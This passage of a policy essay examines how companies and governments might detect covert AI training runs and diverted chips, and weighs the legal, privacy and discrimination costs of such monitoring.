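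The error rates in this illustration come from Rahman and Tajdari's laboratory test of recognising training, which is much easier than recognising concealment. If half of the 99,900 other jobs were lawful training, the classifier would flag nearly all of those too. False alarms would then total about 51,000, and only 0.2% of all alarms would be correct.

The problem is smaller for the largest runs, since at most about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips could exist. If one of those clusters hosted a concealed run, the detector would raise about six false alarms along with the real one, and inspectors could check all of them.

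### Adding a second signal

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. For the detector it is 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. There are 100 concealed runs and 99,900 other jobs, so the odds start at 1 to 999:

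1/999 × 32 ≈ 0.032, a probability of about 3%

Now suppose a flagged customer also pays from an unexplained foreign account, and that this is ten times as common among concealed runs as among other jobs:

0.032 × 10 ≈ 0.32, a probability of about 24%

A third signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 76%. Several mediocre signals can therefore make a good case, but only if they are independent. Signals are independent if, within both the group of concealed runs and the group of innocent jobs, a job that shows one signal is no more likely than the rest of its group to show the others.

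Real signals seldom meet this condition. Suppose the second signal is a regular rhythm in metered power use instead of a foreign payment. It appears in 50% of concealed runs and 5% of other jobs, so its ratio is again ten. But lawful training also produces that rhythm, so it might appear in 40% of the innocent jobs that the detector has already flagged. Among flagged jobs, the ratio is then only 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, and the probability rises from 3% to about 4% instead of 24%.

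Published reports can overlap in the same way. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion but credits reporting by Bloomberg and The New York Times, so the three share some of the same evidence and should not be counted as separate confirmations. C4ADS's own research adds a network of Megaspeed's ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The US agencies' advisory on distillation calls for the same caution when used to support Anthropic's findings, and several of its dates cannot be right.

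ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a better model. One analyst tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route, while another, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing the country's models would need for training and use. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. They could still have shared a mistaken assumption, such as how efficiently Chinese companies use their chips, but neither could have adjusted a result to match the other's.

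Some arguments for suspicion concern only how likely smuggling is in general. CNAS gives four reasons to believe that chip smuggling is widespread, including China's long history of smuggling American technology and the advantages of American chips over those that Chinese buyers can get legally. These two reasons justify expecting more diversion, but they apply to thousands of Chinese companies and cannot show which ones are diverting chips.

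Other evidence fits both explanations about equally well. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* describes a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing with signs of underground construction. The post argues that a data centre could be hidden there and that the site's military purpose would explain the guards. But an ordinary command complex would also have guards and tunnels, so the likelihood ratio for these features is close to one. Cooling equipment and power lines for hundreds of megawatts would be more informative.

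### What companies can establish in each case

A training run on rented computers abroad gives companies the most evidence to combine. The provider can examine the tenant's payments and logins, measure the cluster's power and traffic, and perhaps check the chips' location. These signals fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is strong evidence. For example, a shell company hides the tenant's owner but not the power draw, and smoothing the power draw does not change where the money comes from. The weakest evidence is still about who owns the tenant, which is what the US rule of November 2026 depends on.

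Sellers' records and customs entries can show that diverted chips are not where the buyer said they would be. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in public allegations equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Records from China would be useful because they do not depend on the exporter's paperwork, but many purchases have nothing to do with frontier training. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), for example, lists a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China. To connect missing chips with a large run, an investigator would also have to find the building that houses them.

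When a well-known lab hides the size or methods of its training, foreign AI companies have records of its queries to their models and can test the finished model. A model much better than its declared computing power would suggest may have had more chips, better algorithms or data from a rival. If Anthropic shows that the lab distilled Claude on a large scale, there is less reason to think the lab also had a hidden cluster. Evidence of distillation and evidence of unexpectedly strong performance can therefore weaken each other as signs of a large run, even if both are accurate.

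Training runs are hardest to detect when they use domestically made chips at a state site. The operator rents nothing from a foreign cloud provider and, if it is careful, never queries a foreign model. Foreign chip sellers have no record of the processors. The remaining sources of evidence are images, suppliers of memory and chipmaking tools, and people who disclose what they know.

The scarcity of Chinese chips helps investigators somewhat. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected China's output to reach only 1–4% of US production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. But the estimates are too rough for an analyst to identify missing chips by subtracting those at known sites from estimated production. The 90% interval for Huawei's known site at Horinger is 105,000 H100e wide, so the error at that one site could hide the whole example cluster.

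Power records might narrow the search. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a treaty under which data centres and cryptocurrency mines have been declared, but a developer hides "islands" of chips inside factories. It assumes that a factory must use at least five times as much power as the island inside it, because a larger addition would be noticeable. At Horinger's estimated 2.1 kW per H100e, the example cluster would need 210 MW, and therefore a factory using more than 1,000 MW. The developer could instead split the cluster among seven 150 MW factories, with 30 MW of chips in each.

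Splitting the cluster gives inspectors more chances. Suppose that 500 factories are large enough and seven contain an island. If inspectors visit *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one island is roughly

1 − (1 − n/500)^7

They would need about 174 visits for a 95% chance. With twenty islands among the same factories, about 70 visits would be enough. But smaller islands also fit into smaller factories, so there would be more places to visit.

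The paper sets inspectors a deadline of about two years because computing done in secret loses value as the rest of the field advances. It combines three annual rates from Rahman's study of distributed training (6%, 50% and 3%) into a continuous rate of about 0.49 a year, the inverse of which is about 740 days. A developer with a shorter run could finish well before the deadline.

Such inspections would not happen without a treaty. A state also does not have to use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for the example cluster. They also estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the power needed for the same computation from 140 MW to about 55 MW, though Chinese chips are less efficient to begin with.

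### How much a state could hide

In *Plan A*, a policy scenario that the American nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort could gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". A co-author's post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, gives the median as roughly 0.5% and suggests a similar figure for a secret American project, which the team studied less closely.

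The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out how the scenario traces the chips:

1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases, and suppliers declare their sales.
2. Within a year, governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing, or about 2,800 H100e.
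3. About 1% of sales remain untraceable, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners retired the chips.
4. Satellite images help to find half of these, and governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Plan A relies on companies throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that investigators would use customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others to find chips outside the obvious giant data centres. It says the plan's designers expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the range for a secret project, not to the median.

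These percentages sound small because the scenario's world total is very large. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001%, the total is 280 million, and the range for a secret project is 280,000 to 3.9 million H100e. The median, which the project puts at 1.5 million, could complete the example run in six days. The project argues that the declared data centres would have far more. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, says that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing would slow AI-driven research progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

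Past smuggling suggests that the assumption of competent enforcement matters. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 4% of the 15 million delivered worldwide by late 2025, with a 90% interval of about 2% to 11%. Even the bottom of that interval is above 1.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, while a secret project would have to gather its chips under one organisation. The authorities also have evidence about a large part of the smuggled chips. Still, the scenario requires much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

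An American agency that put the chance of a violation at 24%, as in the example with two signals, would still lack "unambiguous evidence". The project describes its median of 1.5 million H100e as "before accounting for detection", which seems to conflict with the condition about evidence. The two statements are compatible if the condition covers only the gathering of the chips, so that investigators could still discover the cluster once it was running.

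Critics have attacked the conclusions more than the percentages. The scenario gives a secret project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. The co-author's overall estimate is less reassuring, with a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other countries to act.

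Another objection is that researchers may discover an algorithm so efficient that a small hidden share of computing is enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected that researchers would probably find and publish such an algorithm. But another thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would favour whoever has the declared data centres. If the first commenter is right, counting chips will protect a treaty for a much shorter time.

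*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that governments could agree on what the evidence meant. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but judging whether AI progress is dangerous would fall to experts, who often disagree. The objection concerns the plan's threat to destroy computing hardware if the deal collapses, but it also applies to a suspected training run. Two governments could accept the same chip counts and power readings and still dispute whether anyone had cheated. In 2002, American agencies knew the exact dimensions of the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy but could not agree on their purpose.

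Members of the project's team also had different intuitions about secret projects, and the team says further work could substantially improve the analysis. One question it lists is whether governments or private companies could soon make such projects much less viable.

### Who gains from a report

A company's motives affect how far its statements can be trusted. A chip maker that reports diversion loses a customer and may invite an investigation, so its report deserves more weight because it goes against the company's short-term interest. A chip maker's statement that it found nothing wrong deserves much less weight, because the company would want to say this whether or not chips were missing. Serial numbers and inspection records would make the denial more convincing.

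A seller's silence is also weak evidence against diversion. Suppose a seller would report a quarter of the cases among its customers and never make a false report. Its silence about a customer would then multiply the odds of diversion by 0.75, so a suspicion of 24% would fall only to about 20%. If the seller never looked, its silence would not change the odds.

AI labs can have the opposite incentive. Anthropic (2026) urges US policymakers to tighten Chinese labs' access to advanced computing and to disrupt their distillation of American models, which it says could give democracies "a commanding lead by 2028". Its reports of distillation support that policy, which would hold back some of its competitors. The reports may still be accurate, since a company that loses valuable data has good reason to investigate and complain. But Anthropic chooses which campaigns to describe and which evidence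 to publish, so the parts that others can check deserve more weight.

Cloud providers may prefer not to know who owns their tenants. If a data-centre owner asks about a tenant's parent company and learns that it is in Shanghai, the owner's chip supplier may then need a licence. An owner who never asks can keep the tenant and hope that officials cannot prove it avoided the question on purpose. C4ADS notes that exporters must already trace end users down the supply chain, but that gaps in enforcement remain, especially around intermediaries.

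Governments can change some of these incentives. A duty to report every large foreign run removes the choice to stay silent and makes a report less of an accusation. Rewards for tips could instead encourage too many reports, since someone paid for each report gains by filing more. Paying only for confirmed cases would help, although confirmation may be impossible when the suspected site is in China.

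### What would make a report checkable

A useful report lets someone else repeat at least part of the reasoning. For diverted chips, a company could share serial numbers, shipping dates and customs entries. For distillation, it could share account-creation times, payment links and samples of the repeated prompts. It could show these privately to a reviewer with no stake in the result, because publishing them would help future smugglers and distillers avoid detection.

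C4ADS's chip research is a fairly good example of how to report uncertainty. C4ADS states that its analysis covers only a six-month window of government records and that its total is almost certainly too low, so readers know the likely direction of the error. A company that expresses "high confidence" without saying how often such judgments have been wrong gives readers little basis for estimating the chance that it is wrong.

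Outside reviewers can also catch simple mistakes. Marine Corps Times describes errors in a House Republican report, prepared with the help of AI tools, on US-Chinese research ties. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, and that essay had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author affiliated with the Chinese military as Pentagon-funded because it cited US military-funded work. Others could find these mistakes because the publications were available.

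Because AI labs share lists of suspicious accounts, reviewers should label each indicator with who first found it and when, so that later readers don't count it twice.

A record of past errors would allow real error rates to replace the laboratory ones. Each company could publish how many alarms it had investigated, and how many of those it had confirmed, traced to innocent activity or failed to resolve. Without the unresolved cases, a company could appear accurate by counting only its successes. These figures would measure how often a company's alarms were right, but not how many concealed runs it had missed.

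A government could measure what sellers miss by placing test orders through front companies and checking which ones the sellers report. If a seller caught 15 of 20, its measured recall would be 75%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. Sellers would have to pool many tests to get a reliable rate, and someone would have to keep redesigning the fake customers as smugglers changed their methods.

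## Privacy, due process and discrimination

Most customers that a detector flags will be innocent, and the detector also scans everyone it doesn't flag. A lab looking for distillation has to run its classifiers on prompts from people asking about an illness or a divorce. A cloud provider that verifies identities collects passports and bank details, mostly from people renting a server or two. An honest cloud start-up in Malaysia with a short history and heavy debt could lose its chip supply because it looks like a smuggler's front. Researchers of Chinese origin risk suspicion because of where they were born or studied.

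Supporters of monitoring have serious reasons to accept some of these drawbacks. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, and that the chips for rent are the same ones the Pentagon uses in work on automated targeting. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that foreign labs could pass the distilled models on to military and surveillance agencies.

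### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in criminal investigations it usually requires a warrant from a judge. It restricts only the government and those acting for it. Anthropic can therefore scan its own traffic and Amazon can measure the power use of its own servers without a warrant, subject only to contracts and ordinary statutes.

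Officials can also use what a company has already found. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. An agent looked at the powder and tested a trace of it, which proved to be cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he did not need a warrant. By looking, he learned nothing important that the employees had not already discovered, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, which nobody has a right to hide.

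If a cloud provider detects a training run and lawfully gives the FBI its readings, the first part of that reasoning lets agents study the same readings. The second part helps them less. A classifier that reports only "training" or "not training" resembles the chemical test, but training a model is usually legal, so a positive result may reveal something the customer is entitled to keep private.

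The legal position changes if officials prompt the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal regulations allowed, but did not require, private railways to test staff for drugs after certain incidents. The Supreme Court treated even these optional tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable. If a cloud provider classifies its customers' workloads at a regulator's urging, that could also count as a government search.

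A duty to report what a company already knows is therefore easier to defend legally than a duty to search. American internet companies must report child sexual abuse images they know about, but federal law does not require them to search for any. The 2024 cloud proposal likewise would have required providers to report only the foreign training runs they knew of. Compulsory reporting can also be constitutional. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to report large transactions.

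The organisation that receives the reports may also count as part of the government. Gorsuch (2016), in *United States v. Ackerman*, ruled on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit that collects reports of abuse images. AOL's filter had matched the hash of one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the centre, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images without a warrant.

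Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, held that the centre was a governmental entity. Congress had given it duties and powers that no other private body had, the federal government provided up to 75% of its budget, and government or law enforcement representatives held almost a quarter of its board seats. The analyst had also opened the email, which nobody at AOL had done. The Tenth Circuit (2020) later still allowed the evidence against Ackerman because it found that investigators had acted in good faith.

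A clearing house for refused chip orders or suspected training runs would raise the same question. If Congress created it, paid for it and made reporting compulsory, a court could well treat it as part of the government. Its analysts could review whatever a company's staff had already examined, but might need a warrant to open customer files that the staff had not. The law on automated alarms is unsettled. One federal appeals court held in 2020 that a hash match alone allowed police to view a file, and another disagreed in 2021. A classifier's prediction about a workload is much weaker evidence than a hash match, so a provider would be wise to have an employee check it before calling the authorities.

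### What officials can demand from a company

Officials can also demand records without waiting for a tip. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips he had given to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same idea to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that it will reach the government.

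*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The Court held that police should have obtained a warrant before collecting seven days of network connection records for a robbery suspect's mobile phone. It reasoned that such records reveal almost everywhere a person goes and that nobody meaningfully chooses to share them.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned Google's location data for phones near a robbed credit union in Virginia. The Court held that obtaining just two hours of a user's data was a search, even though the user had switched on the location feature. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own although Google stores them. Three justices dissented. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes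 that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

Neither case involved rented AI chips. A tenant's name, payments and contract look like the bank records in *Miller*, while its prompts and stored files look like the documents in *Chatrie*. Power readings are harder to classify. Like phone network records, they are created without the user choosing to create them, but they show what a company's servers did rather than where a person was, so courts would probably protect them less.

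Kerr (2026), a law professor, proposes judging an automated search by what it exposes to human observation, regardless of how much data the software reads. Under this test, if software scanned 100,000 jobs, only what it showed an official would matter. This favours monitoring that never displays a customer's code or data. But Kerr also counts what a result implies, and an alarm about a cluster could imply that its tenant is about to release a new model.

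The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds limits of its own. It distinguishes the contents of communications, such as a prompt, from records about a customer, such as a login address. It allows exceptions when the customer consents, when someone's life is in danger, or when a provider needs to protect its own rights or property. If the Act covers AI labs and chip rental, as seems likely for at least the second, the rules are roughly these:

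| Information | Volunteering it to another company | Volunteering it to the US government | How the government can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as prompts and files | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | Usually a warrant |
| Detailed usage records | Allowed | Only under an exception | A court order based on specific facts |
| Name, address, payment details, connection times | Allowed | Only under an exception | A subpoena, which needs no judge |

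Anthropic could give a distiller's network addresses to Google more easily than to the FBI. To share them with the FBI, it would probably rely on the exception for protecting its property. A cloud provider that noticed a large foreign training run would have a weaker claim to that exception, because a paying customer has taken nothing from it. The provider could ask customers to consent to such reports in their contracts, and the voluntary reporting in the proposed Cloud Security Act could remove doubt about whether it may make them.

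### Foreigners abroad and European customers

In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. A Chinese lab with servers in Malaysia can expect no more protection. The Stored Communications Act does cover foreign customers of American providers, as a federal appeals court held in 2011, but intelligence agencies can instead collect foreigners' communications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A special court approves the general procedures for this collection, but not each target. The customers most likely to be monitored for hidden training runs therefore have the least protection against it, and they usually cannot find out that it happened.

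European customers have more protection, even when the provider is American, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU. It protects people's data, not companies', so it generally doesn't cover a French lab's power readings but does cover its engineers' names and login addresses. A provider needs a legal ground to use such personal data. Preventing fraud can qualify, but an American reporting duty does not count as a "legal obligation", because only EU law or a member state's law can create one. An order from a foreign authority does not by itself justify handing data over either. If a provider's software automatically closes a freelance programmer's account, the programmer might be able to demand that a person review the decision. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

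The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives telemetry some protection. Cloud providers must try to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it, so a provider with European tenants could have to break one law to obey the other. The provider could reduce the conflict by reporting only a job's size and dates. The US government would then know that a large run took place in Europe, but would have to ask European authorities who was behind it.

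### Objections to the 2024 cloud proposal

When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, civil-liberties and industry groups objected. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned of large collections of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could try to steal. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) described the requirements as a threat to free speech. A dissident who rents a server to publish criticism of a government, for example, has good reason not to hand over a passport.

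Industry groups doubted that the rule would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal but also expected the measures to fail. CCIA (2024), a trade association, added that Commerce might be exceeding the powers Congress had given it. Cloud companies would save money without the rule, but the doubt about its effectiveness is reasonable, as the Chinese AI developer's front company in Kuala Lumpur illustrates.

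Some groups offered alternatives. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed that providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. A developer hiding a run would sign a false certification, though prosecutors could then charge it with lying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on "abuse deterrence programs". A provider that took other steps against misuse, perhaps as part of a consortium, would be exempt from the identification requirement. This would shift attention from customers' identity documents to their conduct.

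Most of the privacy objections concern identity checks on ordinary customers. They are much weaker against a rule limited to very large training runs, because ordinary customers don't rent 100,000 chips. But the Global Network Initiative also objected to the reports on AI training.

### Named researchers and altered answers

Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, but did not say in its February disclosure whether the indicators it shares with the authorities include names. A junior engineer who queried Claude on an employer's orders could be refused a visa and never learn why. Once Anthropic has used an engineer's identity to connect anonymous accounts to a company, it can usually report the company without naming the engineer. Investigators would lose little, except where the individual is the only lead to a hidden project.

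The NSA, CISA and FBI advice to alter answers for users suspected of distillation is riskier. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this only when they are highly confident a request is malicious, and not to tell the user, who therefore cannot contest it.

If Anthropic altered every answer to a distiller's account, it could harm innocent people even if it had identified the account correctly, because the account can also carry requests from a reseller's other customers or from users of a Chinese chatbot. Someone who asked the chatbot about a drug dose, for example, could get a subtly wrong reply. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that will not degrade the service for legitimate customers. It already summarises Claude's hidden reasoning, which makes the output less useful for training without giving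 anyone a false answer.

### Bans based on ownership

A company can also lose access because of who owns it. Taken literally, Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely. Under the US rule of November 2026, a data centre that rented Volvo more than about 760 H100s could also need a licence for its next chips.

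Bans based on ownership are easy to state and do not require anyone to prove misconduct. They also make it harder for a Chinese lab to avoid a restriction by opening an office in Singapore. But they exclude harmless subsidiaries and miss front companies whose registered owners are local. An ownership test is fairer than judging a company by its employees' nationality, since a parent company can often order a subsidiary to share its computers or models.

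How much due process a company gets depends heavily on which list it is on. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the electronics company Xiaomi on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department based this designation largely on Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, which hundreds of other business people had also received. A federal judge blocked the designation in March, and the department withdrew it in May.

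Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List have fewer options. Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies. A listed company can ask the committee of agencies that listed it to remove it, but cannot appeal the committee's answer within the department. Megaspeed is now in this position, although Commerce has not found that it diverted any chips. The government does have a reason to act before hearing from the company, because a smuggler who received notice of a hearing could use the time to place more orders.

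### The China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It had real crimes to pursue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Department of Justice China-Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) lists cases including the theft of General Electric's trade secrets. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology from GE's aviation business.

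Three MIT Technology Review reporters, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, examined the Justice Department's China Initiative as a whole. They used the department's announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, which somewhat understates their success because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China.

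The cases against academics were furthest from the programme's purpose. *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative* (Neote, 2021) found that prosecutors had charged only a handful of academic scientists by April 2021, none with economic espionage. The charges were for grant fraud, false tax returns and false statements. The first academic to go to trial, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, was acquitted after a mistrial. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022. They did win a conviction against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber for lying about his Chinese ties and failing to report income. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* quotes the analyst Emily Weinstein, who thought that grouping cases like Lieber's with espionage "does more harm than good".

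The disparity predated the programme. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) analysed 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants, and inferred each defendant's ethnicity from their name. Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be innocent, broadly defined to include anyone against whom prosecutors never proved a serious crime. Kim considers benign explanations as well as bias. MIT Technology Review reports that Kim's later study, covering cases up to 2020, again found people of Chinese heritage more likely to be charged under the Act and significantly less likely to be convicted. Just under half of all defendants allegedly stole secrets for China's benefit, whereas the Justice Department had said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

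ASEE Prism (2022) reports that, towards the end of the programme, prosecutors in two cases tried to bar any mention of it in court, expecting defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that it had created a harmful perception that they did.

An investigator looking for hidden AI projects could easily repeat the mistake by listing researchers with Chinese degrees or ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and then searching their records for wrongdoing. Almost all of these researchers would have ordinary jobs, and the suspicion could drive some of them to China, which would help the projects the investigator was trying to find.

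The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows a better approach. Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up, then searched its network logs and found that he had uploaded confidential files about its AI computing systems to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. This evidence of his conduct would have been just as strong against an employee of any background.

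### What the safeguards would give up

Baker and colleagues warn that verifying AI rules could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they propose several limits. Those limits, and the others that critics of monitoring usually ask for, all weaken detection to some degree.

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | Detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Identity checks and scanning of ordinary customers | Small runs, and large ones split among many providers |
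| Content-blind telemetry | Exposure of code, data and prompts | The purpose of a run, and most distillation |
| Notice and appeal | Lasting damage to customers wrongly flagged | Some secrecy, since evaders learn that someone has noticed them |
| Deletion limits | Old records that hackers or officials could search | Evidence for slow investigations |
| Independent audit | Bias and abuse that customers cannot see | Very little, though auditors also see private data |

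For cloud providers, a size threshold best balances detection against customers' privacy. Baker and colleagues favour one, and Tan suggests detailed checks only for customers who use more than a certain amount of computing. A customer renting just under 760 H100s, the November rule's threshold, could do less than 1% of the example run in 90 days. Thresholds are less useful to AI labs, because a distiller can spread its queries thinly, as Xiaomi did.

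Content-blind telemetry also suits cloud providers better than labs, because a lab's best evidence of distillation is the prompts themselves. Labs could bar staff from reading an account's prompts until software has linked that account to many others. This would protect most customers' privacy but might miss a small, careful campaign.

A provider could notify a customer that it has restricted an account and say which documents would restore it, without listing the signals that led to the decision. If even this notice would ruin an investigation, a court could allow the provider to delay it. The Stored Communications Act already permits delays of up to 90 days at a time in some cases, and the example training run also lasts 90 days.

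Rules requiring deletion do more damage if they treat all records alike. If each of 100,000 chips produced nine readings a second, the 90-day example run would generate about 7 trillion readings. The provider could delete these after a month and keep one summary line a day, recording the number of chips in use, the hours and the classifier's result. Those 90 lines would still be useful in an investigation as slow as the one into Megaspeed, but nobody could later run a better classifier on the deleted readings.

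Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could, for example, use monitoring hardware to shut down a rival's data centre. This would slow the response to a real violation but would not affect detection.

An independent auditor could check for discrimination by comparing how often alarms prove correct for different groups of customers. Suppose investigators clear 95% of the Chinese-owned customers that a provider flags, but only 60% of the others it flags. The provider is then probably flagging Chinese-owned companies on weaker evidence, and could require stronger evidence for them with little loss of detection. The auditor would need to know each customer's ownership, so the provider would have to keep some of the data that privacy groups want it to delete.
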